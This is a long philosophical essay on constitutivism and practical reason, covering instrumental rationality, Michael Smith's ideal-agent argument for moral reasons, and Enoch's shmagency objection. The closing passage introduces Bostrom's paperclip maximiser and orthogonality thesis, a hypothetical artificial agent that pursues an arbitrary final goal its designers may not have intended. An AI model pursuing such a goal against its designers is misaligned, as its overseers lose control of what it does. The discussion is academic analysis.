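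Korsgaard's conclusion also seems too strong for ends that people think are worthless. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who decides to go to a party although he thinks going is crazy. If he is going, he should bring beer, but he forgets. He has made a practical mistake, even though he thinks nothing required him to go or made going worthwhile. Wallace similarly discusses cleverness, the skill a person can show in pursuing ends she doesn't endorse. If the instrumental principle applied only to ends with some further authority, it would be hard to explain what mistake the forgetful guest or an incompetent burglar makes.

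If the principle is narrow, Nora's end leaves her no rational option except to study, so Korsgaard can fairly ask where the end gets that authority. The wide form gives the end no authority of its own, because it rules out only the combination of keeping the end and refusing the means.

But Raz offers an argument that Korsgaard could use against this reply. Suppose the wide form gives Nora a reason either to study or to drop the exam. She would conform to that reason by studying, and Raz thinks people have reason to do whatever would conform to a reason they have. So Nora has a reason to study, but only because she intends to pass. The same argument gives a would-be murderer a reason to buy poison. Raz finds this unacceptable because nobody can create a reason to poison someone just by deciding to kill him.

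Defenders of the wide form can avoid this result by saying that the principle describes a kind of coherence and doesn't give anyone a reason. The murderer who intends to poison his victim and won't buy any poison is incoherent, whether or not he has a reason to buy it. This answers Korsgaard, but it means that the principle no longer gives Nora a reason to study.

### Dreier and the tortoise

Dreier argues that the instrumental norm has a special status. On his version of the principle, which Raz quotes, if you desire something and believe that a certain action will get it, you ought to do that action.

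His argument draws on a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles shows a tortoise two premises about a triangle and the conclusion that follows from them. The tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts it, and Achilles adds it to the premises, but the tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds another statement linking all three premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. The tortoise lacks the ability to get from premises to a conclusion, and no further premise can supply it.

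Now imagine that Nora is never moved by the thought that something is a means to what she wants, rather than just being lazy about anatomy. We might try to help by giving her another desire, for example by offering her a thousand pounds to start following the instrumental principle. She wants the money and sees that following the principle is the way to get it, but that makes following the principle a means, and she isn't moved by means. A desire to be rational would be just as useless, because any desire we add will help only if she can already be moved to take the means to what she wants.

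Moral norms are different, because if Nora didn't care about other people, a bribe or a wish to be liked could still get her to treat them decently. Dreier concludes that desires can't give people a reason to follow the instrumental principle, since the principle has to be in place before any desire can give them a reason.

The regress gives low-brow constitutivists what they need by showing that nobody can have hypothetical reasons without some capacity to respond to means. But it shows only that an agent must have this capacity, and the Nora who skips studying uses it to get to the cinema. The regress doesn't refute Korsgaard either, because she could agree that no desire supports the instrumental principle, which she wants to ground in the agent's autonomy. It is more awkward for Humeans who hold that every norm depends on a desire. Finlay escapes it only because he treats the link between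 intending ends and intending means as a truth of logic rather than a norm.

### Whether instrumental rationality is distinct

Raz denies that any special norm connects means with ends. He thinks philosophers have treated two things as one, and that neither is a distinct kind of rationality.

One is the reason people have to make worthwhile things possible. In Raz's example, Annabel has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food, although feeding the child isn't one of her ends. If passing anatomy is worthwhile, Nora has the same kind of reason to study, and she would still have it if she lost interest in the exam. If passing isn't worthwhile, then normally her intention to pass gives her no reason to study.

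The other is the ability to deliberate and act effectively. Nora's fault is that she isn't functioning well as an agent, even if failing the exam turns out, by luck, to be good for her. But Raz thinks the same defects affect which ends people adopt. A teacher who believes he ought to care about his students may be too self-indulgent to start caring. Another teacher does care and knows that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but is too self-indulgent to write them. Both are weak-willed, though only the second fails to take the means to his end. Raz concludes that "there is no such thing as instrumental irrationality".

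Sobel agrees with most of this but not with the conclusion. He says the first teacher may also be frustrating an end he already has, such as living by his own advice. Even if he isn't, the example may show only that instrumental rationality covers more than philosophers thought. Sobel proposes a broad notion that includes failing to adopt the ends one recommends to oneself. Such failures are "executive", meaning that the person doesn't carry out what her own attitudes call for. They differ from mistakes about what is valuable much as an invalid argument differs from a valid one with a false premise. Logicians agree more about validity than about which premises are true, and Sobel thinks this explains why instrumental rationality seems less problematic than other norms.

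Sobel is right that discovering a larger category doesn't abolish the smaller one. But a low-brow constitutivist can't simply adopt his broad notion, because it applies to people who form views about which ends they ought to have. Railton's girl in the car puts up with the ride to reach her end, and she need not have formed any view about which ends she ought to have. We still need a norm about means and ends alone to cover her case. Raz also observes that some animals pursue ends without being able to adopt them for reasons. He argues that the ability to reason about ends transforms how human beings reason about means, so the human capacity isn't just the animal one with something added. That may be true of human beings, but it doesn't show that every agent must be able to reason about its ends.

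### Sylvan's doubts about means

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan goes further and doubts that taking means plays any fundamental role in practical rationality. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, not a means to it. Buying the blocks is a precondition of building, as eating breakfast may be a precondition of writing a paper. Sylvan thinks that most steps in an extended activity are either parts or preconditions, and that people use the word "means" for both.

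This objection doesn't affect Broome's version of the principle. Sylvan might call Nora's studying a precondition of passing, but Nora still believes that she won't pass unless she studies and that she won't study unless she intends to. Those beliefs are enough for the principle to apply.

Sylvan's argument from alienation is harder to dismiss. Someone who treats her actions purely as tools, like a factory worker who cares only about her wages, no longer shares in the point of what she is doing. Sylvan thinks full rationality can't require such alienation, and suggests explaining rational action by what people do things for the sake of. Nora might study for the sake of becoming a nurse, and become a nurse for the sake of caring for people. This explains why studying could mean something to her. But if Nora cares about the exam only because her job depends on it, memorising the bones of the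 hand may well be alienating without being irrational.

Sylvan also argues that being rational always makes an attitude better in some way, whereas complying with the instrumental principle is valuable at most for what it produces. On this view, an intention that achieves nothing is no better for having fitted someone's ends, just as a bad cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Defenders of the principle can deny that being rational always makes an attitude better. A poisoner who brings the poison is more coherent than one who forgets it, but it is hard to see how that makes his intention any better.

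### What each view explains about Nora

The low-brow view explains why we can expect Nora to study if we know what she intends and believes. Someone who has ends is generally disposed to take means to them, and Dreier's regress shows why she doesn't need a further desire to do so. If its account of wanting allows for lapses, the view also explains why Nora's behaviour this week is a mistake by her own standard. But it doesn't explain why she should study instead of giving up the exam.

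That requires a view about which ends are worth keeping. Korsgaard's appeal to unity explains why Nora can't drop every end as soon as it becomes tedious, but not why she should keep this one. Raz's principle is more helpful here. If passing would let her become a good nurse, she has a reason to study, whatever she feels like doing on Thursday. If the certificate is worthless, she has no reason to study for its sake, but something is still wrong with her if she still intends to earn it and refuses to study.

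## The ideal agent who must want to help others

Nora can't use the low-brow view to work out whether her exam is worth passing. Michael Smith thinks a constitutivist can do better without assuming anything more about agency. He starts with agents who pursue whatever they want and argues that everyone who can have reasons at all has a reason to help others.

Suppose a woman called Iris is as capable as anyone could be. She knows everything there is to know about her world, always takes the best means to her ends, and wants only to breed orchids. She bears other people no ill will, but she cares what happens to them only if it affects the orchids. On the low-brow view, nothing is wrong with her as an agent. Smith has to find something wrong, and he can't just call her selfish, because that would assume the morality he hopes to establish.

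### The argument Smith gave up

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that the ideally rational desires on which people's reasons depend must be immune to reasoned criticism, which meant they had to be fairly general, fit together and survive full knowledge of the facts. But Iris's love of orchids could pass all these tests. Smith therefore added that a desire gives reasons only if every possible being whose desires were immune to criticism would share it. He included all possible beings because, if all actual people happened to want nothing but pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident.

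He expected moral argument to bring about this agreement. As people became better at critical thinking, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and the desires of coherent people would follow their beliefs.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modeled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another. Each has studied the other's premises and found grounds for rejecting them. To say which of them started from credible premises, we would already have to know what is desirable, which we were supposed to learn from the agreement of ideal reasoners. In 1994 Smith had blamed such failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now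 admits that he couldn't explain what either is without assuming which conclusions are right.

Smith also no longer requires all reasons to be the same for everyone. If two friends respond differently to the same job offer because they want different lives, he now thinks both respond as they should. In his view, only moral reasons have to hold for everyone, and he looks for them in the nature of agency rather than in anyone's moral convictions.

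### From toasters to ideal agents

Smith defines an agent as a being with the capacities to know what its world is like and to realise its desires in it. This low-brow account covers kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects, and doesn't require any of them to see anything as good. He also thinks we can know by reflection alone that there are agents. Someone who wonders whether she can know anything in this way attends to the question because she wants an answer and believes that attending to it may provide one, so she is an agent.

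Smith thinks the meaning of "agent", like that of "toaster" and unlike that of "pebble" or "cloud", includes a standard for what makes a good one. One agent is better than another, as an agent, if it is better at finding things out and getting what it wants, much as Smith thinks one parasite is better than another if it is better at feeding itself at its host's expense. An ideal agent fully meets this standard.

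Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, says that an ideal agent has and exercises these capacities maximally and robustly. Her capacities are maximal if, as far as possible, she could find out what the world was like, however it was, and get whatever she wanted. They are robust if she would still do nearly as well in situations where she was slightly less than ideal, so that her success isn't a fluke.

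Iris seems to meet this standard until we consider her life over time. Suppose that in ten years she will lose interest in orchids and want to learn the cello. If she now wants the orchids to flourish regardless of what she will want later, she may sign a contract with a gardener that she can never cancel, and have no money left for lessons. She may not care whether she will still be able to think clearly by then. If things turn out well for the older Iris, it is only because the younger one happened not to want anything that would harm her. Smith thinks a capacity that depends on such luck is fragile.

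Smith concludes that an ideal agent must want two things for their own sake: to keep the capacities of an agent, and not to interfere with her own later use of them, unless that use would itself be interference. She also needs self-control for times when she is apathetic or weak-willed. He suggests that this could be as simple as a disposition to pinch herself when she isn't inclined to do what she believes she has most reason to do, if the pain gets her to do it.

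Iris's capacities also depend on other people. Somebody taught her to read, and anyone might deceive or rob her. If people leave her alone only because they happen not to want to bother her, her success is again partly luck. So Smith argues that an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents, who all want everyone to have the capacities of an agent and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. An ideal Iris would be one of these agents, so she would have the same desires, which Smith calls the desires to help and not to interfere.

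Finally, Smith holds that people have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want them to do in their circumstances. Everyone therefore has a reason to help, a reason not to interfere and, beyond that, a reason to do whatever she wants. He calls the first two reasons moral because they are non-hypothetical, meaning that they hold whatever a person wants. Sharks and infants don't have these reasons, since they can't think of helping or not interfering as options they have, but people still have reason to help them.

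This is close to a high-brow conclusion, but Smith doesn't claim that every agent already wants to help. Iris doesn't, and she is still an agent. The desires to help and not to interfere belong to the standard for agents, much as goodness is the standard for desire on Saemi's view. If Smith's argument succeeds, it shows only that Iris is a worse agent than she could be, not that she will help anybody.

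### Wanting to believe something

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) derives the same desires from a conflict between the two capacities. Suppose a woman wants to believe that her brother is innocent. If she is ideal at realising her desires, she will believe it whether or not he is innocent. If she is ideal at knowing the world, what she believes will depend on whether he is. She can't do both, so Smith thinks the Humean idea of an ideal agent who may want anything is contradictory. He removes the conflict by giving the ideal agent a dominant desire not to interfere with her own knowledge, meaning one that overrides every desire that isn't part of being ideal.

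I think the Humean can avoid the contradiction more simply. An agent isn't any less capable for failing to draw a square circle, since nobody can draw one. Similarly, someone who believes only what is true can't also believe her brother is innocent whether or not he is, so failing to do this needn't be a defect. The definition in *The Ethics of Agency* seems to allow this reply, since it requires ideal agents to realise their desires only as far as they can be realised.

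The later papers no longer make the desires to help and not to interfere dominant. These desires must be "suitably strong", but Smith says that people's other reasons sometimes outweigh the moral ones. This makes the view more plausible as an account of morality, because it lets people spend time on art and friendship when they could be helping someone. But it weakens the argument about luck. If Iris's love of orchids can sometimes outweigh her desire not to interfere with her neighbour, his safety from her depends partly on how much she happens to love orchids.

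### Whether a good agent has to last

*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) is the most detailed published criticism of Smith's argument. Among other things, Bukoski challenges the assumption that an ideal agent must have whatever she needs to remain ideal, as far as this is under her control. He points out that a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target, so a good thing of its kind doesn't always last. Unless Smith can explain why agents differ from missiles in this respect, he may have chosen the account of agency that best suits his moral conclusion.

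Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, replies that any capacity has to last until it has done its job, even a missile's capacity to seek heat, which must last until the missile reaches its target. She argues that the job of an agent's capacities is never done, because realising one's desires is an atelic activity, meaning that it has no built-in point of completion. Telling a joke is complete at the punch line, but spending time with friends has no such point, although people eventually stop. Lindeman admits that eating a peach seems to complete the desire for one, but she thinks that the things people want for their own sake, such as caring for their families or keeping healthy, can't be completed.

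That is true of most people, but Smith's argument is supposed to cover every possible agent. Suppose Iris wants only to see one particular orchid flower in three years' time, and nothing after that. She has to maintain her capacities until then, just as the missile does. Lindeman can say that the function of agency is to realise whatever desires an agent has, including any that Iris may acquire later. But Iris doesn't care about those, and the disagreement between her and Smith is about whether that makes her a worse agent.

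### From oneself to everyone

In *The Magic of Constitutivism*, Smith (2015) quotes the philosopher Eric Wiland's warning that people who extract reasons from agency may resemble people who pull rabbits out of hats. If Smith's argument contains a trick, it is most likely in the step from an agent's concern for her own future to concern for everybody.

In 2013 Smith based this step on symmetry, drawing on Derek Parfit. Iris directly controls only what she believes and wants now. She can influence what she will believe and want in ten years, but she can influence what her neighbour believes and wants in much the same way. Smith therefore thinks it would be ad hoc to require her to protect her own future capacities but not his. Bukoski objects that the two cases obviously differ, because the woman who will play the cello is Iris and the neighbour is someone else. He thinks Smith needs to explain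 why this difference is irrelevant without already assuming that morality is impartial.

Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need the general claim about symmetry. Agents depend on one another, so Iris could damage her own future by harming someone she will later need. Perhaps the boy next door will become the only surgeon who can save her sight. She could in principle come to depend on anyone, and an ideal agent has to be ready for every possibility, however unlikely. So she must want to help everyone and interfere with no one.

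But why couldn't Iris just want to protect her own capacities, and help other people when that would protect them? Lindeman answers that even an ideal agent doesn't know the future, and so can't always tell whose help she will need. This is reasonable for ordinary people, but it fits awkwardly with Smith's ideal agent, who is supposed to know everything about which means lead to which ends. And even if Iris is uncertain, she can be kind to the boy as insurance, just as someone may pay into a fire fund without caring about fires in other people's houses.

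The boy who might grow up to be Iris's surgeon might also grow up to burn down her greenhouse. Lindeman notes in a footnote that helping someone may enable him to interfere with the helper later, and says that Smith has to explain why this doesn't count against helping. If Iris has to prepare for every possibility, keeping her neighbours weak would protect her against some of them. I don't see how a concern for her own capacities could rule this out in general.

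Smith's latest version relies less on what Iris might need and more on the people around her. He considers three ways the Humean could make her secure: other people's desires might happen to fit with hers, she might be powerful enough to dominate them, or she might live out of their reach. In each case, he says, a small change would leave her exposed. In his own ideal world, someone who lost the desire not to interfere would still believe she had most reason not to interfere, and her self-control would bring the desire back.

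This shows that an agent is safer among people who want to help her, but not yet that she is a worse agent if she doesn't want to help them. A toaster works more reliably in a house with good wiring, but the wiring doesn't make it a better toaster. Smith gets from the first claim to the second by counting only a whole community of agents as ideal. Someone who ranks agents one at a time, as we rank toasters, can accept that Iris would benefit from kind neighbours but deny that Iris must be kind.

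Smith defends his choice by arguing that if two theories of an ideal agent explain equally much with equally few assumptions, we should prefer the one on which ideal agents have and exercise their capacities more robustly. But a theory could make its ideal agent secure simply by having her want very little. Someone who wants only to sit quietly in a room has few ways to fail. Smith can answer that she would hardly exercise her capacities, but then he has to weigh how much an agent can do against how safely she can do it. An Iris who dominates everyone can do a great deal. Smith says he hasn't yet shown that his account of the ideal agent is the best.

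### From the ideal agent to Iris

Suppose Smith is right that an ideal agent would want to help. The actual Iris still doesn't, and it isn't obvious why an ideal Iris's wants should give her a reason to. Bukoski argues that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In the argument about agency, an ideal agent is an excellent member of its kind, like an excellent toaster. In Smith's older theory of reasons, an ideal agent is someone whose desires are beyond rational criticism. Even if people have reason to do what someone with such desires would advise, it doesn't follow that they have reason to do what an excellent member of the kind would want.

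Lindeman tries to connect the two. Smith's older theory requires the adviser to be well informed, because someone ignorant of the facts can form correct beliefs about what is desirable only by luck. Lindeman says the same is true of an adviser who doesn't care about protecting her judgement, since she may want something she can best get by impairing it. The adviser must therefore have whatever desires protect her ability to think, and those are the desires that make someone an excellent agent.

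I think this works for the desire to keep one's own thinking clear. It is less convincing for the desire to help everyone, because an adviser could think clearly about orchids and be indifferent to most people. Smith's adviser is like a financial adviser who also works for everyone else in town. Smith's adviser may give Iris excellent advice, but Iris can ask why she should prefer it to advice from someone who knows just as much and cares only about what Iris cares about.

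Smith does allow the adviser to take account of Iris's limitations. He describes a man who wants only pleasure and would get more of it in the long run by choosing an apple over a chocolate. The man's ideal counterpart would easily choose the apple. But the man could resist the chocolate only by pinching himself, and if the pinch would hurt too much, his counterpart would want him to eat the chocolate. People therefore don't always have reason to do what an ideal agent would do in their place.

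If Iris accepted the advice, she would still need to know what it required her to do. Smith thinks the reasons to help and not to interfere are strikingly similar to familiar moral requirements. A man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and doesn't bother to turn up gives her a false belief and spoils her evening. A father who teaches his daughter that nobody outside the family can be trusted damages her ability to find things out and to get what she wants.

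Bukoski doubts that the resemblance is so close. Smith's examples suit his theory well because the victims lose some of their power to know or to act. It is less clear how the theory covers someone who holds a dying man's hand. She doesn't restore his capacities, and leaving him alone wouldn't interfere with them.

The two reasons are also vague. Extreme agony can stop a person from acting at all, and the faintest pain doesn't. Smith says there is no exact point between them at which causing pain becomes interference. He thinks further argument may make the reasons more precise, and that where it doesn't, people can agree on social rules. This seems a fair answer to the vagueness, but it doesn't help Iris, who has no interest in such rules unless they affect her greenhouse.

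Leffler reaches narrower conclusions from desire-based theories. In his thesis, he argues that all agents have reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents in satisfying their respective desires. In *A Reason to Know* (2023), he also argues that such theories commit us to a universal desire that gives everyone a reason to know their surroundings. Iris already acts on her reason to know her surroundings, since an unexpected frost would kill her orchids. The argument about cooperation could give her a reason to trade cuttings with another grower who deals fairly with her, but not a reason to help a stranger who has nothing to offer her.

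## The person who asks why she should be an agent

Iris could also accept everything Smith says about ideal agents and not care. Even if caring about strangers makes someone a better agent, she may still prefer to be a better orchid grower. The same response works against high-brow arguments. Suppose Greta means to cheat her business partner, and a constitutivist proves to her that every agent as such aims at the Good and that cheating him conflicts with this aim. Greta finds no mistake in the proof, but says that she doesn't much care about being an agent.

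Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, built an objection to constitutivism around people like Greta, whom he calls shmagents. A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says agents must have, and she performs "shmactions" instead of actions. Enoch's shmagent is answering Korsgaard, who holds that people make themselves into unified agents by acting. The shmagent replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and adds that she is perfectly happy without that aim.

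Enoch is willing to grant any account of agency, and even that certain norms come with it, but he asks why those norms should matter to Greta. Suppose she is playing chess in a building that is about to collapse, and her best move is to advance her rook. That gives her no reason to stay and advance it. What is correct in chess matters to her only if she has some reason to be playing, and the rules of chess can't supply that reason. If agency is like chess, the constitutivist has proved only that Greta has a reason to deal honestly with her partner if she has a reason to be an agent.

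This threatens the constitutivist's claim to have found non-hypothetical reasons. If Greta's reason to be honest depends on her wanting to be an agent, it is hypothetical. If it depends instead on a reason to be an agent that she has regardless of what she wants, the constitutivist hasn't explained where that non-hypothetical reason comes from.

### Whether anyone can leave

Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can quit agency the way they can quit chess. Korsgaard says we are "condemned to choice and action", and Katsafanas says any attempt to avoid acting is itself an action.

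Taken literally, the claim that agency is inescapable is false. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, points out that people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. Someone who wants to escape agency does have to act first, perhaps by taking a pill. But Silverstein compares this to leaving his office, which he can do even though he has to start from inside it.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, agrees that people can stop being agents by falling asleep, lapsing into a coma or killing themselves. He calls agency inescapable for two other reasons. It has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, since playing chess, running a business and giving up either of them are all ways of acting. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player who wonders whether to go on with the game isn't making a chess move, but if Greta wonders whether to go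 on being an agent, she has to weigh reasons for and against, which is what agents do.

Greta can't really argue with the constitutivist while being indifferent to agency, because asking for reasons and responding to them is part of agency. If she is indifferent, her words only sound like an argument, and Ferrero says that she is then no more of a threat than a parrot taught to recite a "shmagency mantra". Railton used the same kind of argument against the woman who wanted tulips and asked why she should bother about means.

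Enoch complains that this shows at most that the sceptic can't exist, not that she is wrong. Ferrero accepts that he has disarmed her without refuting her, and he thinks this is enough. It probably is for someone who wanted to know whether constitutivism is coherent, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to have something to say to Greta.

### Asking from inside and from outside

Velleman thinks Greta's question is ambiguous. She could be an agent considering whether to remain one, or something else considering whether to become one.

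Agents ask the first kind of question all the time. Silverstein's examples include whether to take a nap, whether to have a general rather than a local anaesthetic, and whether to jump on a grenade to save one's comrades. Each asks whether to suspend or end one's own agency, and sometimes the right answer is yes. Enoch suggests that this is awkward for constitutivists, because a norm of agency that recommended giving up agency would seem to undermine itself.

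Silverstein disagrees. Suppose that action constitutively aims at pleasure. People who chase pleasure too deliberately often get less of it, so an agent with this aim might do best to stop deliberating and go to sleep. This would still be good advice because of her aim of pleasure. On a constitutivist view, the norm applies to Greta because she is an agent now, whether or not it is good that she is one. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* likewise argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

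The case is stranger if Greta finds that she has no reason to be an agent. She ought to stop immediately, but any step she took to stop would be another action she had no reason to take. Ferrero thinks this paradox makes it doubtful whether we can sensibly demand that agents justify their present agency. He allows that some theories of what agency involves might imply that there is no reason to be an agent, and he leaves it to their defenders to show otherwise.

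The other version of the question is asked from outside agency, and Silverstein argues that it makes no sense. He becomes an agent again every morning when he wakes up, but he doesn't wake up for a reason, and it would be ludicrous to tell him while he slept that he had a reason to wake up. Enoch could reply that shmagents have reasons for shmaction instead. But Silverstein could equally say that rocks perform "ractions", and that wouldn't raise a serious question about what reasons rocks have for them.

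In a later paper, Enoch replies that "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" looks like a good question before anyone distinguishes the two versions. It does, but this may be because we naturally imagine an agent asking it. To challenge Silverstein, Enoch needs an example of a being that has reasons but can't act for them, and it is hard to think of a convincing one.

### Playing under protest

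Enoch adds that even if agency is inescapable, Greta could say that she has to play the game but will do it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without accepting its aim as her own.

Ferrero answers by considering people who play ordinary games half-heartedly. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint may make only legal moves and care only about surviving. Ferrero says this person is pretending to play, since he would break the rules at once if that helped him. But pretending is an intentional act, so anyone who pretends to be an agent already is one. People can also be reluctant to do what agency requires, as the weak-willed often are. Ferrero thinks this shows only that being an agent can be hard work.

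This is a good answer to someone who claims to be faking agency altogether, but Greta isn't faking. She plans the fraud carefully and carries it out. She refuses only to give the aim at the Good any weight when she decides what to do. Similarly, a conscript who can't leave the army really does march, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to march well.

Ferrero would say that the conscript can judge marching from outside, by asking what he has reason to do, but that nobody can judge agency this way. That is true if the standards of agency determine people's reasons, but Greta's complaint was that nobody had shown that they do. Her being stuck with an aim doesn't show it either, since people can be stuck with all sorts of things. Silverstein remarks that there is little point in asking whether a man should be falling when he is falling from a great height and can't stop.

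### How an aim could give anyone a reason

In *Teleology and Normativity*, Silverstein (2016) asks how constitutivists get from an aim to a reason. Velleman and Katsafanas say that an aim sets a standard of success. If I throw a ball of paper at the bin and miss, I have failed, but only in the sense that I didn't achieve my aim. It doesn't follow that I had any reason to throw the paper.

The same is true of standards that come from a thing's function. A knife made of cotton is a terrible knife, but even a knife-maker has no reason to use steel unless she or somebody else needs a knife that cuts. Silverstein judges that his wife would be a terrible assassin, but he doesn't fault her for it. Greta could likewise agree that she is a terrible agent without faulting herself.

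We could close the gap by adding that people have reason to achieve their aims, or at least that they must take the means to their ends (the instrumental principle). But Silverstein thinks a constitutivist can't assume this, because it is one of the norms whose authority she set out to explain. The objection also applies to the low-brow view, though it matters little if a low-brow constitutivist already treats the instrumental principle as a matter of coherence rather than a source of reasons.

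His solution is to add a theory of what reasons are. Practical reasoning normally ends in an action or an intention, so if agency has an aim, practical reasoning has the same one. Silverstein proposes that a reason for action just is a consideration that figures in practical reasoning that achieves its aim. If Velleman is right that action aims at self-understanding, then Greta's reasons are whatever considerations help her work out which action would make most sense to her. Accepting this and then asking what those considerations have to do with her reasons would be confused, like accepting that water is H2O and then asking what H2O has to do with water.

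If this is right, the shmagency objection fails. Enoch allows in his later paper that such an explanation may be possible. But Greta may grant that some consideration would figure in successful practical reasoning, as Silverstein defines it, and still wonder whether it is a reason for her. G. E. Moore raised similar doubts about attempts to define goodness in his "open question" argument. Silverstein expects to overcome such objections but doesn't try to in the paper. The reply to Enoch therefore depends on a theory of reasons that someone could reject without being mistaken about agency.

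Believers may be in a better position than agents here. According to *How and When to be a Constitutivist* (Hanson 2024), Enoch's objection fails entirely against norms of belief and loses much of its force against moral norms. If the man who said he had no interest in the truth about his brother tells us he is happy to be a "shmeliever", we can take him at his word and stop asking him whether his brother did it, but Greta's partner still loses his money if she says she is a shmagent.

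### Which aim is easier to disown

It is hard to imagine a shmagent who lacks only the low-brow aim. She would be very like an agent but never pursue anything she wanted. She couldn't ask the constitutivist a question in order to hear the answer, because asking would be a means to something she wanted. Ferrero's reply works well against her. But this helps the constitutivist very little, since Greta can meet every low-brow standard by cheating her partner efficiently.

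A shmagent without the high-brow aim is easy to imagine, because Greta is one. She has wants and plans and follows proofs, but she doesn't aim at the Good. Railton's Humean individuals are like this too, and he thinks they are agents.

Silverstein and Ferrero both object to the idea that something could lack the constitutive aim of agency and otherwise be much like an agent. Silverstein compares it to a game called "shmess", which is just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Ferrero repeats an old joke that explains the telegraph as a very long dog that wags its tail in Springfield when you pat it in Boston, and then says that a radio works the same way without the dog.

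If agents can act for reasons only because they aim at the Good, then a being without that aim would be like a squirrel or one of Frankfurt's wantons. Enoch promised to grant the constitutivist's account of agency, so Silverstein can fairly expect him to accept this consequence. But a theory of agency is implausible if it implies that Greta has no more reasons than a squirrel. Enoch's objection then becomes an argument against high-brow accounts of agency, which is less than he wanted but still a serious problem for those accounts.

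Ferrero makes a similar point by distinguishing the general concept of agency from particular conceptions of it, such as Korsgaard's. He defines agency in general as the capacity to act on one's view of what reasons there are, and to ask for and give reasons. A shmagent who can do all this is offering a rival conception of agency under another name. Ferrero argues only that agency in the general sense is inescapable, and admits this concept may be too thin to yield any substantive norms.

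That leaves high-brow constitutivists open to a charge of equivocation, which *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) sets out. Critics say that constitutivists argue that nobody can escape a very general kind of agency, but then derive norms from a more specific, optional kind. Greta can't avoid being an agent in Ferrero's sense while she argues. But the constitutivist still has to show that anyone who is an agent in that sense also aims at the Good, and inescapability doesn't help with that.

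### Whether agency has a nature

Both the low-brow and the high-brow view assume that all agents have something in common. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts this. In a passage that Walden quotes, Millgram compares actions to games, which on Wittgenstein's account share no single feature. Even if people could do nothing but play games, it wouldn't follow that they must be doing anything in particular.

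Millgram also compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Programmers had to invent structured programming, and it would be crazy for computer scientists to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. He thinks asking what actions must be like is equally unpromising, and that we should instead ask which ways of organising our activity would be worth having.

In *Segmented Agency* (2013), Millgram criticizes the common picture of an agent as someone who has fitted her goals and values into one consistent pattern. He thinks human beings are "serial hyperspecializers", who adapt closely to one niche and later to another, so their lives come in segments. He contrasts them with an imaginary species he calls Piltdown Man. Its members look around when they are born, load a program that suits the place, and run it until they die, as yak herders in the mountains or fishermen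 on the coast. Millgram thinks practical reasoning looks like merely finding means to ends only if we assume that people are like this, with ends that are not open to question.

This is a challenge to anyone who thinks that instrumental reasoning is all there is, but a low-brow constitutivist can make the weaker claim that an agent takes the means to whatever ends she has at the time. A comics artist who retrains as a helicopter gunner still does this, though she has new ends and may have new ideas about what counts as a reason. The challenge is more serious for Korsgaard, because she holds that a person's principles have to unify that person over time.

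Walden doubts that anyone can prove that agency has no nature. Philosophers may have failed to find one because they haven't looked in the right place. And an argument that agency can't have a nature has to start from some description of agency, such as Millgram's idea that people can reprogram themselves. That description looks very much like an account of agency's nature.

Walden suggests instead that agency is an "essentially contested" kind, a term that the philosopher W. B. Gallie applied to art. Artists are under pressure to do something new, but a work that no possible audience could recognise as art isn't art. The boundaries of art keep moving, and arguing about them is part of what artists do. Walden thinks that people who invent new ways of living are in the same position. A French professor needs students and colleagues who treat her as one. Even a religious hermit has to live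 in a way that an imaginary onlooker could tell apart from a Thoreau-style experiment.

If Walden is right, a constitutivist can never conclusively show that agency has some interesting aim, because an enterprising agent can always contest it. When Greta says that she is happy to be a shmagent, she is taking part in the argument about what agency is.

Walden hopes that constitutivists can still draw something moral from this. He thinks that to take part in that argument, people have to recognise that others have some standing in how they live, and this recognition is central to contractualist moral theories. He offers this only as a sketch, and the step from recognition to morality is large. Greta can't defraud anyone unless her partner and her bank recognise her as a businesswoman, so she has a reason to care what they think of her. But she can act on that reason by keeping convincing accounts.

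## The paperclip maximiser, and what follows for goals and subgoals

Greta needs convincing accounts whether she wants the money for a yacht or for her mother's operation, because either way she has to satisfy the bank. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that something similar is true of artificial agents, so we can predict some of what they will do without knowing what they ultimately want. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. The machine wants paperclips as a miser wants gold coins, without meaning to use them, but it may be far better than any miser at getting what it wants.

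### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine the goal its designers intended.

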